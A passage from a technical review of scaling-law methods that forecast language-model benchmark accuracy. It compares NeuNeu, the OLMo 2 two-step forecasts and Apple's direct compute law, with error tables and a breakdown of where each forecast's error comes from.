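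This could affect the testbed, whose smallest models have 11 million parameters. Gadre and colleagues searched widely for good settings, but only at about 20 tokens per parameter, and they reused those settings for the over-trained models. Still, poor tuning is a weak explanation for the 28 irregular tasks. If loss corresponds to capability whenever the training data stays fixed, as *Small-Scale Experiments* assumes, a badly tuned model has a higher loss and a correspondingly lower accuracy, so it stays on the same curve from loss to accuracy. Tuning would then affect step 1 of a forecast far more than the curve shapes that Lourie and colleagues sorted.

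### A neural network in place of the link function

The three people who wrote the reanalysis also worked on *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which cites the 39% as a reason to abandon fixed formulas. They replaced the link function with NeuNeu, a small neural network trained on past runs to predict how accuracy curves tend to continue. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for a logistic law, the S-shaped formula that Bhagia and colleagues use.

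NeuNeu has 19.5 million parameters and works on one training run at a time. Its first input is the run's accuracy on a task at each checkpoint (a saved state of the model) so far, along with the compute used between checkpoints. Its second input is the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 tokens of held-out text. An average loss would reduce these to one number, and two models can have the same average while doing well on different tokens. The network returns five estimates of the accuracy at a chosen later point, ranging from low to high, and the middle one is the forecast.

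The researchers trained the network on 144 runs from DataDecide, a public collection of models. The runs cover six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 training corpora, which gives 9,504 accuracy curves over the 66 tasks. To test the network, they gave it the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run and had it forecast the remaining 80%. The new runs included the Pythia family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, and models trained on a corpus missing from the network's training data.

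The researchers report separate errors, in points, for ten benchmarks. In this table, the constant guess is each task's average accuracy in the training data, and "history only" is a version of the network that receives past accuracies but no token probabilities.

| Benchmark | Constant guess | Logistic law | History only | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.59 | 4.01 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| PIQA | 4.56 | 2.61 | 1.38 | 0.74 |
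| Social IQa | 2.37 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.53 | 2.79 | 1.46 | 1.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.29 | 3.20 | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| Winogrande | 3.45 | 1.66 | 1.77 | 1.46 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.87 | 4.96 | 2.18 | 1.91 |
| MMLU | 3.87 | 3.57 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.83 | 4.68 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| BoolQ | 7.03 | 6.47 | 5.69 | 5.28 |

Some benchmarks remain much harder to forecast than others, even for NeuNeu, which assumes no particular curve. Its error on BoolQ is ten times its error on HellaSwag. Comparing each error with that of the constant guess also accounts for how much a benchmark's scores vary. NeuNeu's error is 92% lower than the constant guess's on HellaSwag, 48% lower on MMLU and only 25% lower on BoolQ.

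The headline average mostly reflects MMLU. The 66 tasks appear to be the 57 MMLU subjects, each counted separately, plus the other nine benchmarks, since weighting the errors in the table that way reproduces both headline averages almost exactly. NeuNeu is still more accurate than the logistic law when each of the ten benchmarks counts once, with an average error of 1.8 points against 3.6. But the weighting weakens another result, that NeuNeu forecast 13 randomly chosen tasks withheld from training as well as it forecast the rest. A random draw of 13 would include about 11 MMLU subjects, so this is mainly evidence that the network can apply what it learned from some MMLU subjects to others.

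The comparison gave the logistic law one advantage and two disadvantages. The researchers gave it the true validation loss at every later checkpoint, so it had no step 1 error. But they fitted one logistic curve per task to runs on many different corpora, while Gadre and colleagues had found that each training corpus needs its own curve. They also gave the logistic law no accuracies from the run it was forecasting. This last difference probably matters most, since the researchers estimate that about 90% of the improvement comes from the version that uses only past accuracies.

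A broken neural scaling law, a more flexible formula that allows one break in the curve, beat the logistic law on only four of the ten benchmarks. An existing network for extending learning curves in general, which received the accuracies from the same first 20% of each run, performed about as well as the logistic law. NeuNeu's advantage seems to come from combining a run's own history with learned patterns in how language models usually develop.

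These results support the view that a curve can be forecast without following a simple formula, but they don't show that the 28 irregular tasks can be forecast. The researchers don't report errors by class, and their one clear link to the reanalysis is CommonsenseQA, which was nonmonotonic in the original testbed but scales cleanly in the DataDecide models. NeuNeu also solves an easier problem than a two-step forecast does. It requires the first fifth of the target run, so it extrapolates over only a fivefold increase in compute, much less than was needed to reach the 6.9B targets in the testbed. Because the run must already be under way, a developer can't use NeuNeu to decide whether to start a large one.

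NeuNeu can help researchers decide whether to continue a training run. After 20% of training, it picked which of two runs would have the better final accuracy 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law. Its uncertainty estimates were also close to correct, with 77.6% of the true accuracies falling inside a range meant to contain 80%. All 66 tasks are classification tasks, and the researchers caution that tasks that require a written answer may scale differently.

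## Forecasts of eight multiple-choice benchmarks for the OLMo 2 models

Lourie and colleagues sorted curves by shape and didn't test any forecast on a held-out model. Bhagia and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), ran that test on two of the institute's open models, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, forecasting their scores on each benchmark from much smaller models. The forecasts were within about 2 points of the actual scores on four benchmarks, but 8 to 11 points too low on the two ARC tests.

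### The small models and the fit

The researchers trained 16 small models, which they call a model ladder, one for each combination of four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters) and four amounts of training text (20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter). The small models share the target models' architecture and mix of training text. Training all 16 took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is 3.2% of the compute used for the 7B model and just under 1% of that used for both targets combined.

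Both target models are far outside the range of the ladder. The 7B model has over five times the parameters of the largest small model and was trained on 15 times as many tokens. The 13B model, trained on 5 trillion tokens, has about 10 times the parameters and 20 times the tokens. Multiplying the two ratios gives an extrapolation distance of roughly 80 for the 7B model and 200 for the 13B model.

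Developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each training update) towards the end of a run, which improves the final model. Ai2 had planned the 7B model's schedule for 5 trillion tokens but stopped at 3.9 trillion, before the rate had finished falling. Bhagia and colleagues therefore began by training the model on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate to a tenth of its peak, as in the small models.

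For step 1, they fitted five constants per benchmark to 16 data points, one from each small model, with the task loss averaged over the last five checkpoints. For step 2, they fitted four constants to about 1,400 points, using nearly all the checkpoints of every run. Gadre and colleagues had only six points for their link. The sigmoid came from Meta's Llama 3 team, who had used it on ARC-Challenge.

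They also added one artificial point to the step 2 data, with a task loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%. This point sets the sigmoid's upper limit by assumption, since small models on the lower part of the curve can't determine it. The fitted curves therefore level off at 99% on HellaSwag and 100% on the other seven benchmarks. How steeply accuracy rises toward that limit still depends on the small models.

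The group forecast accuracy on eight of the ten multiple-choice benchmarks in the OLMES standard, leaving out BoolQ and Winogrande because accuracy on them didn't rise steadily across the small models. All scores are for ranked classification with five worked examples in the prompt.

### Errors on the 7B and 13B models

The table gives forecast and true accuracy in percent and the chained error in points.

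| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B true | 7B error | 13B forecast | 13B true | 13B error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 0.6 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 0.8 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 1.2 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 1.2 | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 3.1 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 5.2 | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 |
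| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 8.0 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 10.4 | 52.7 | 63.8 | 11.1 |
| Average error | | | 3.8 | | | 4.2 |

Bhagia and colleagues describe the forecasts in the first four rows as "within 2 points" for both targets, but the HellaSwag forecast for the 13B model is off by 2.1.

Some of these forecasts were harder than others because accuracy rose by different amounts between the largest small model and the 7B model. The largest small model scored about 64% on HellaSwag and 36% on MMLU, and the 7B model scored roughly 17 and 13 points higher. On PIQA, accuracy rose only some 7 points, from about 75%, so an error below one point is less impressive there. Accuracy rose most on ARC-Challenge, from about 40% to 61.9%, but the forecast rise was only about half as large.

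The 7B and 13B forecasts come from the same fitted curves, so the 13B column is not an independent second test. On ARC-Challenge, the forecasts were off by more than 10 points for both models, but the forecast gain from the 7B to the 13B model was 1.2 points, close to the true gain of 1.9. The forecast gain was less accurate on ARC-Easy, at 0.6 points compared with a true gain of 2.6.

The forecasts are still inaccurate when averaged across the benchmarks. For both models, six of the eight forecasts are too low, so the errors mostly add up instead of canceling. The mean forecast accuracy is 2.7 points too low for the 7B model and 2.8 for the 13B model, a larger error than any single forecast in the first four rows. By contrast, Gadre and colleagues forecast average accuracy well even though their forecasts for individual tasks were inaccurate.

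### How errors in the two steps combine

The published errors for each step make it possible to trace where a miss came from. Write L for the target's true task loss, L̂ for the predicted loss, g for the fitted link function and A for the true accuracy. The chained error then splits exactly into two parts:

g(L̂) − A = [g(L̂) − g(L)] + [g(L) − A]

The first bracket is the effect of predicting the wrong loss. The second is the step 2 error, meaning the error that would remain if the forecaster knew the true loss. When the loss error is small, the first bracket is close to the slope of the link times that error:

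accuracy error ≈ slope × (L̂ − L) + step 2 error

The sigmoid's slope is negative and equals a·k·s·(1 − s), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))). At the midpoint, L = L₀, the slope's magnitude is |a|·k/4.

For ARC-Challenge, the fitted step 1 formula is L = 702,975/N^0.79 + 38.45/D^0.20 + 0.65, which predicts a task loss of about 0.78 for the 7B model. That was 7% too high, or about 0.05 above the true loss of about 0.73. The link has a = −0.78, k = 5.91 and L₀ = 0.71. Both losses are close to the midpoint, where accuracy falls by about 1.1 points for every 0.01 increase in loss, so the step 1 error lowered the forecast by about 5.6 points. Even with the true loss, the link would have underestimated the actual accuracy of 61.9% by another 4.7 points, a relative error of 7.6%. The two errors add up to 10.3 points, close to the actual miss of 10.4.

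Rounding in the published constants has little effect on this arithmetic, but it matters for a full forecast because the exponents have only two decimals and apply to numbers in the billions and trillions. Changing an exponent from 0.20 to 0.204, which still rounds to 0.20, shrinks the data term by about 11% and raises the forecast by more than a percentage point. For ARC-Challenge, the published constants give an accuracy of about 53%, while the researchers got 51.5% with the unrounded ones.

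The same split works for every benchmark without using the constants. The part of the chained error from step 2 is the relative step 2 error multiplied by the true accuracy, and the rest comes from step 1. Bhagia and colleagues give the direction of the step 2 error for four benchmarks. For the other four, the table shows the direction that agrees with the slope rule. All figures are for the 7B model, and a minus sign means the forecast was too low.

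| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Points per 0.01 of loss | Points from step 1 | Points from step 2 | Chained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +1.3% | 0.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| PIQA | −2.0% | 0.6 | +1.1 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| HellaSwag | −0.3% | 1.4 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Social IQa | +4.3% | 1.0 | −4.0 | +2.8 | −1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | −11.7% | 0.4 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | +1.3% | 0.7 | −1.1 | −4.1 | −5.2 |
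| ARC-Easy | +13.3% | 0.6 | −4.2 | −3.8 | −8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | +7.0% | 1.1 | −5.7 | −4.7 | −10.4 |

A large error in predicted loss doesn't always cause a large error in predicted accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss was 11.7% too low, a larger error than on ARC-Challenge, but it added only about 4 points of error to the accuracy forecast because accuracy changes slowly with loss on that benchmark. With ARC-Challenge's slope, it would have added about 11 points. Accuracy changes fastest with loss on HellaSwag, where the forecast succeeded because the predicted loss was off by only 0.3%. OpenBookQA's loss forecast was as good as MMLU's, and nearly all of its accuracy error came from the step that converts loss to accuracy.

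### Why the loss forecasts for the ARC tests failed

The fitted floor E for ARC-Easy, 0.56, is too high. The true task loss was about 0.53 for the 7B model and 0.51 for the 13B model, both lower than the formula allows for a model of any size. Rounding in the constants is too small to explain the gap. Step 2 could not have corrected this error.

The CommonsenseQA forecast erred in the other direction, predicting a lower loss than both target models had. Its fitted loss floor is 0.00, the lowest value the researchers allowed. On both benchmarks, the small models' results were evidently not enough to predict where the loss would start to flatten.

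The forecast error on ARC-Challenge seems to come from the exponent for model size, which is 0.79, compared with 0.20 for HellaSwag. With such a high exponent, the size term falls from 0.20 for the smallest model to about 0.01 for the 7B model, so adding more parameters barely lowers the predicted loss. The formula predicts a loss only 1.3% lower for the 13B model than for the 7B model, but the actual loss fell by more than 3%.

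A developer could perhaps have anticipated the errors for ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, because the step 1 curve fit the small models worst on those two of the eight benchmarks, missing by 1.18% and 1.05% on average. But the fit for ARC-Challenge was off by only 0.48%, nearly the same as MMLU's 0.46%, and its error on the 7B model was five times MMLU's.

When Bhagia and colleagues simplified step 1 to predict task loss from compute alone, the error for the 7B model fell from 13.3% to 5.3% on ARC-Easy and from 7.0% to 2.4% on ARC-Challenge, but rose from 1.3% to 4.3% on MMLU and from 0.3% to 2.1% on HellaSwag. They describe the compute-only version as generally worse, and reject it because it predicts the same loss for an over-trained model and a compute-optimal one that used equal compute. That reason is sound, but compute alone gave a slightly lower average error over the eight benchmarks,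 about 4.4% against 5.2%, entirely because of the two ARC tests.

The link from task loss to accuracy also adds error on these benchmarks. The researchers think the small models didn't show how steeply the sigmoid rises. That is plausible for ARC-Challenge, where the best small model had a task loss of about 0.9 and the midpoint is at 0.71, so the fit used only the lower half of the curve. But it can't explain all of the error, because the link was accurate to 0.3% on MMLU, where the small models were even further from the midpoint, and its prediction was 4.5% too low on ARC-Easy, where they had already passed it.

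The forecasts generally improved when the ladder included larger models. On MMLU, the chained error was about 12% when the part of the ladder used took only 0.1% of the 7B model's compute, compared with 1.3% for the full ladder. Adding bigger models helped more than training the existing ones for longer. The ARC tests were again the exception, with slightly lower errors when less of the ladder was used. The researchers suggest checkpoint noise as the reason. Another possibility is that the formula has the wrong shape for these tests, in which case more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

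### Accurate forecasts from errors that cancel

The forecast for Social IQa was accurate largely because the errors in the two steps partly cancelled. Step 1 overestimated the loss by 4.3%, which lowered the forecast by 4.0 points, and step 2 overestimated the accuracy by 4.7%, which raised it by 2.8 points. The chained error was therefore only 2.0%, or 1.2 points. If both errors had gone in the same direction, the forecast would have missed by almost 7 points, and Social IQa would rank next to ARC-Easy in the table. The errors on PIQA also partly cancelled, though the effect was smaller, with errors of 2.0% and 2.3% chaining to 1.0%.

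MMLU and HellaSwag are the method's most convincing successes because their accurate forecasts didn't depend on errors cancelling. For the 7B model, each of the two steps on its own was within a point on both benchmarks, and on HellaSwag the two errors added.

BoolQ is the extreme case, with a loss error of 11.4%, a link error of 4.3% and a chained error of 1.8%. It would have been a fifth success if judged by the chained error alone, but the researchers had dropped it as unsuitable. Winogrande, the other benchmark they dropped, had a link error of 23.7% and a chained error of 8.9%.

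The errors for Social IQa also partly cancelled on the 13B model, where the step errors were 3.6% and 2.9% and the chained error was 2.7%, again smaller than either. This would be expected, since the two targets are similar in size and were forecast from the same pair of curves. It doesn't show that the errors would cancel for a much larger model, because the slope of the link from loss to accuracy changes along the curve and the two errors needn't grow at the same rate.

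### Other losses give a different ranking

Bhagia and colleagues repeated their forecasts using the same small models but with three alternatives to task loss as the step between compute and accuracy. The first used validation loss on C4, as Gadre and colleagues did. The second used a loss over all the answer options, which also accounts for the probability the model assigns to wrong answers. The third skipped loss and predicted accuracy directly from N and D with a single formula.

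The table gives the chained error for the 7B model in points, converted from relative errors where necessary.

| Benchmark | Task loss | C4 loss | All-options loss | No loss step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 1.1 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
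| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 13.4 |
| Average | 3.8 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

With C4 loss, ARC-Challenge goes from the worst forecast of the eight to the second best, and HellaSwag drops to the bottom three. A list of "predictable benchmarks" based on the first column would have little in common with one based on the second. PIQA is the only benchmark with a small error in every column. ARC-Challenge has an error above 10 points in three of the four columns.

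C4 loss also has the lowest average error, as it does on the 13B model, where it averages 3.5 points against 4.2 for task loss. Bhagia and colleagues still made task loss their main method because it did best on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. They chose it after seeing the target models' scores, which a developer forecasting an untrained model can't do, so the MMLU errors of 0.6 and 0.3 points slightly understate the error that developer should expect.

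C4 loss improved the ARC-Challenge forecast partly because the errors in the two steps offset each other. Given the 7B model's true C4 loss, the link still underestimated accuracy by 6.0%, or 3.7 points, which is only a point better than the link from task loss. The rest of the improvement came from step 1, whose curve underestimated the C4 loss by 2.0%. This raised every accuracy forecast, and on ARC-Challenge it happened to counter the link's underestimate. With task loss, the errors in the two steps were in the same direction.

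On the 13B model, the error in the predicted C4 loss grew to 3.8%, and the accuracy forecast got worse on all eight benchmarks. The forecast error rose from 0.9 to 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge and from 1.0 to 5.1 points on OpenBookQA. This is a drawback of forecasting every benchmark from one general loss, because an error in step 1 shifts all the forecasts in the same direction. Forecasts through task loss use a separate step 1 curve for each benchmark, so each has its own error.

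Schaeffer and colleagues identified the problem that accuracy depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one, and the all-options loss seems a natural way to address it. Given the true loss, it improved step 2, with an average error over both targets of about 2.8%, compared with 3.6% for task loss. But its values fall in a very narrow range. On PIQA, a model that is guessing has an all-options loss of 0.69 and a model with 83% accuracy has 0.65. Accuracy therefore changes by about 8 points for every 0.01 of loss, over ten times the slope of the task-loss link. By the error rule, this steeper link requires a far more accurate step 1, and step 1 was not accurate enough. On ARC-Challenge, the link was accurate to within 0.4%, but the predicted loss was off by 4.8% and the final accuracy forecast missed by 13.1 points.

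Forecasting accuracy without first predicting loss gave the best forecast for HellaSwag but failed badly on ARC-Challenge. This method uses a single formula with seven constants, which the researchers could fit only to the 16 final checkpoints because the intermediate ones were useful only for linking loss to accuracy. The fit failed on CommonsenseQA, where the curve ignored the number of parameters and so predicted the same accuracy for small and large models trained on the same number of tokens.

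### How much a new fit changes the errors

Even with task loss and the same 13B target, the errors depend on the details of the fit. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, forecast the 13B model again from ladder models, in a paper mainly about checkpoint noise. The two groups overlap and used the same pair of formulas. These are the relative errors in accuracy for the six benchmarks that appear in both sets of results:

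| Benchmark | Original fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| PIQA | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| HellaSwag | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 17.5% | 9.7% |

The ARC tests remain the hardest to forecast, although their errors fell by almost half. MMLU's error rose from 0.3 to about 2 points, taking it from the most accurate forecast of the six to the least accurate outside the ARC tests. Social IQa now has the most accurate forecast, but elsewhere in the same paper Heineman and colleagues put its error at around 2 to 3%. Differences of a point or two are therefore too small to rank the benchmarks. The gap between the ARC tests and the other four is much larger, and it remained under the new fit.

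## Apple's forecasts of twelve benchmarks with and without the loss step

More than half of the ten-point error in forecasting OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge came from mispredicting its loss. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted accuracy directly to compute instead, and forecast the same benchmark to within 0.7 points for their own models. They conclude that direct forecasts are simpler and more accurate than two-step forecasts, which go through loss. Their direct forecasts are good on most of the twelve benchmarks they tried, but they compared them with two-step forecasts on only five.

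### The models and the direct law

The group ran 130 training experiments, using models with up to 17.6 billion parameters and training them on up to 357 billion tokens. Three quarters of the training text came from the web, 15% was code and 10% came from a collection of math problems with worked solutions. The main forecasts use only the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At a fixed ratio, compute determines both model size and the amount of data, so a formula based on compute alone is enough.

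Six of the twelve benchmarks are multiple-choice: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The other six require the model to produce the answer itself: LAMBADA, GSM8K, the programming tests HumanEval and LBPP, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and WebQS. MMLU is not among the twelve. Krajewski and colleagues point out that a two-step forecast is awkward for written answers because it isn't obvious which loss to use as a proxy for, say, the share of programs that pass their tests, a choice that a direct forecast avoids.

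Their law is

−log Q′ = A / C^α

Here C is compute, and Q′ is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The researchers fitted the constants A and α separately for each benchmark. For five of the multiple-choice tests, they measured the chance level by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The measured level was 29% on ARC-Easy and 21.5% on ARC-Challenge, although both tests have four options.

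On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, accuracy rises increasingly fast at low compute and then slows down. The researchers first considered a plain power law for accuracy, but it can't produce this S-shape because it bends only one way. The law above reproduces it because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q′ by the same factor, and the effect of that factor on accuracy depends on how accurate the model already is.

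HellaSwag shows how this works. The published table of constants makes sense only if its columns list e^(−α) and ln A under the headings A and α. Read that way, HellaSwag has α = 0.287 and A of about 656,000, so ten times more compute multiplies −log Q′ by 0.52. The curve then gives these values:

| Compute (FLOPs) | −log Q′ | Q′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.45 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.30 | 0.10 | 33% |
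| 10²⁰ | 1.19 | 0.31 | 48% |
| 10²¹ | 0.61 | 0.54 | 66% |
| 10²² | 0.32 | 0.73 | 80% |
| 10²³ | 0.16 | 0.85 | 89% |

Accuracy rises by about 7, 15, 18, 14 and 9 points with successive tenfold increases in compute. The curve is steepest where −log Q′ equals 1, which is always 37% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. On HellaSwag, this point is 53% accuracy, reached at about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Near a perfect score, −log Q′ is almost equal to 1 − Q′, so the remaining errors shrink as an ordinary power law.

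Taking logarithms once more turns the curve into a straight line, log(−log Q′) = log A − α·log C. A forecaster has to estimate only the line's intercept and slope from the small models, because the law fixes the lower and upper limits of accuracy in advance. However, it assumes that enough compute would raise accuracy to 100% on every benchmark, which can't be true of a test with mislabeled questions.

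### Errors on the twelve benchmarks

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, leaving out any that scored less than 5 points above chance, and then forecast the accuracy of larger ones. They list eight sizes of larger model at this token ratio, from 7.7 to 17.6 billion parameters. Half of these used at most about twice the compute of the largest model in the fit. The published errors are averages over all the larger models, so they probably understate the error on the largest.

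The table also shows the approximate rise in accuracy from the largest model in the fit to the 17.6B target, calculated from the constants the researchers fitted to all their runs. The last column gives the error of a broken neural scaling law, which here has six constants.

| Benchmark | Direct law, points | Direct law, relative error | Rise in accuracy, points | Broken law, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
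| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.6% | 3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Winogrande | 1.2 | 1.6% | 7 | 3.6 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 1.9% | 4 | 0.9 |
| LBPP | 1.5 | 13.4% | 6 | 0.7 |
| WebQS | 1.7 | 7.3% | 8 | 0.3 |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 5.1% | 12 | 2.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 2.4% | 7 | 5.6 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 3.5% | 7 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 6.2% | 14 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% | 9 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 9.7% | 24 | 8.1 |
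| Average | 2.0 | 4.7% | | 2.5 |

When the benchmarks are ranked from smallest to largest relative error, instead of error in points, LBPP falls from fifth place to last. WebQS drops from sixth to tenth because the models answered only about 23% of its questions correctly, and HellaSwag rises from eleventh to seventh.

Dividing each error by the rise in accuracy gives a third ranking. ARC-Challenge clearly has the best forecast by this measure, with an average error of about 7% of the rise. On PIQA the error is more than a third of the rise, so a developer can learn little about how far the benchmark will improve from a forecast that looks accurate in points. GSM8K has the largest error in points, but its accuracy also rose by far the most, and the error is about a quarter of that rise.

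The broken law was more accurate than the direct law on six of the twelve benchmarks, though the difference on SciQ was negligible. Its average error was higher because it missed by more on the benchmarks that were hard to forecast, including ARC-Easy, where its error was three times the direct law's. The direct law, with two constants, seems safer than the broken law, with six, when a developer doesn't know in advance which benchmarks will be hard to forecast.

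### Adding a ceiling below 100%

In an appendix, the researchers added a third constant to the law to allow for a ceiling below a perfect score:

−log Q′ = A / C^α + E

The highest rescaled accuracy is then e^(−E). With this change, the error fell from 3.0 to 0.8 points on HellaSwag and from 1.5 to 0.2 on PIQA. The fitted maximums were 0.91 and 0.90, which would be plausible if some questions are faulty. The original law therefore probably overestimated accuracy on both benchmarks. Across all twelve benchmarks, the average error fell from 2.0 to 1.5 points.

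A ceiling can improve a forecast even if its value is wrong. On WebQS, adding a ceiling of 0.51 reduced the error from 1.7 to 0.3 points, though the researchers consider that value unlikely to be correct. Over a short extrapolation, a false ceiling can bend the curve by about the right amount. It would do more harm over a longer one, because the forecast could never rise above it.

The same appendix shows how much the errors depend on the fitting method. On seven benchmarks the best ceiling was 1, which reduces the formula to the original law, but the errors still changed, from 1.5 to 0.7 points on LBPP and from 5.6 to 6.4 on GSM8K. The main remaining difference is that the researchers used ordinary least squares to fit the original law and a method that gives less weight to outliers to fit the version with a ceiling. A difference of less than a point between two benchmarks in the table is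 therefore weak evidence that one is more predictable than the other.

### The comparison with two-step forecasts

Krajewski and colleagues also made two-step forecasts from their own runs. Step 1 predicts a negative log-likelihood from compute. For step 2 they tried both a straight line and the four-constant sigmoid that Bhagia and colleagues use. These are the averages they report:

| Forecast | Relative error | Error in points | R² on the fitted models |
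|---|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 2.0% | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Broken law | 2.7% | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two-step, straight line | 6.7% | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two-step, sigmoid | 6.4% | 4.7 | 0.974 |

The paper describes these average errors as covering all benchmarks, but the direct law's average relative error over the twelve is 4.7%. The reported 2.0% is its average over only five: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The broken law's reported average and the standard deviations also match those five. All five are multiple-choice tests, so the comparison leaves out every benchmark that requires a written answer, where the direct law had its largest relative errors.

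The paper plots the two-step forecasts for individual benchmarks but doesn't list their errors. The largest errors can be bounded from the published averages and standard deviations. If those statistics cover the same five benchmarks, the worst forecast was off by between 6 and 9 points with the sigmoid and between 6 and 11 with the straight line. The direct law's worst error on the five was 3 points.

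According to Krajewski and colleagues, the two-step curves often fitted the small models better than the direct curves did but forecast the large models worse. Their example is ARC-Challenge, where the two-step sigmoid fitted more closely than the broken law. In their averages, however, both two-step methods have a lower R² than either direct method. On these five benchmarks, the curves that fitted better generally also gave better forecasts.

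### Whether the errors compound

The researchers attribute the gap to the second step amplifying errors from the first. In the OLMo 2 forecasts, the errors from the two steps added up on ARC-Challenge but partly canceled on Social IQa, so a second step doesn't always make a forecast worse.

The number of steps may also matter less than it seems. Suppose that loss follows L = E + B/C^β, where E is now the floor of the loss. The direct law can then be rewritten as

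−log Q′ = A · ((L − E)/B)^(α/β)

This is a link function from loss to accuracy, so the direct law makes the same forecast as a two-step method with this link. In practice, with this formula for loss, the forecaster has to fit seven constants in the sigmoid version but only two in the direct law. The direct law is also fitted to accuracy against compute, while a two-step method fits the loss and then the link, without checking how well the combined curve follows accuracy as compute grows.

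The broken law has six constants and still did better than both two-step methods, so having fewer constants can't be the whole explanation. The fitting target may matter more. The researchers found that nearly all the losses they tried tracked accuracy closely within their own set of models. A curve from C4 loss to accuracy was typically off by 0.2 points on HellaSwag and 0.9 on ARC-Challenge. They conclude that the choice of loss hardly matters. For OLMo 2 7B, however, switching from task loss to C4 loss turned the ARC-Challenge forecast from the worst of the eight into one of the best.

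The two-step forecasts may also have been weaker than necessary. They missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, more than the 3.8 points for OLMo 2 7B, even though Apple's targets were much closer to the small models. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the link to intermediate checkpoints and added an artificial point at perfect accuracy, but Krajewski and colleagues don't mention doing either. The direct law beat one simple two-step method, which doesn't show that direct forecasts are better in general.

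### The opposite result for OLMo 2

Bhagia and colleagues also compared the two approaches and preferred two steps. For the 7B model, their single-step forecasts missed by an average of 4.2 points across eight benchmarks. Their main text gives the average single-step error as more than 30 points, but this is probably a total, since the eight errors add up to about 34.

With that correction, the two studies disagree much less. The single-step forecast was more accurate on HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA, and the two-step forecast on the other four. The two-step forecast had a slightly lower average error, 3.8 points, but without ARC-Challenge both methods average 2.9 points.

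The single-step formula for OLMo 2 also had seven constants fitted to only 16 models, while Apple's law has two constants fitted to dozens of runs, all with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The poor ARC-Challenge forecast for OLMo 2 is therefore evidence against the seven-constant formula but provides little evidence about Apple's simpler law.

OLMo 2's small models had several different token ratios, so Apple's main law wouldn't have suited them. Krajewski and colleagues do have a version for that case:

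−log Q′ = A/N^α + B/D^β

Apple's single-step formula with separate terms for model size and data has the same form as the usual formula for loss, without the floor. To test it, Apple held out every run above 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and every run with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. The average error on these runs was 1.8 points, or 6.4% relative. A single-step formula can therefore handle size and data separately, at least when extrapolating as far as this study did. Nobody has yet published a test of this version on the OLMo 2 models, which would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement over the loss step.

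In a third comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast GSM8K accuracy for the largest Delphi model, which solved about 26% of the problems. Their two-step forecasts from smaller models alone were close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. A sigmoid fitted directly to compute did better here too, missing by 12 to 13 points, but neither forecast was usable. The main problem was that they had fitted the link from loss to accuracy to scores near zero, which contain almost no information about when accuracy will start to rise. Errors compounding across the two steps mattered less.

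### How much compute a forecast needs

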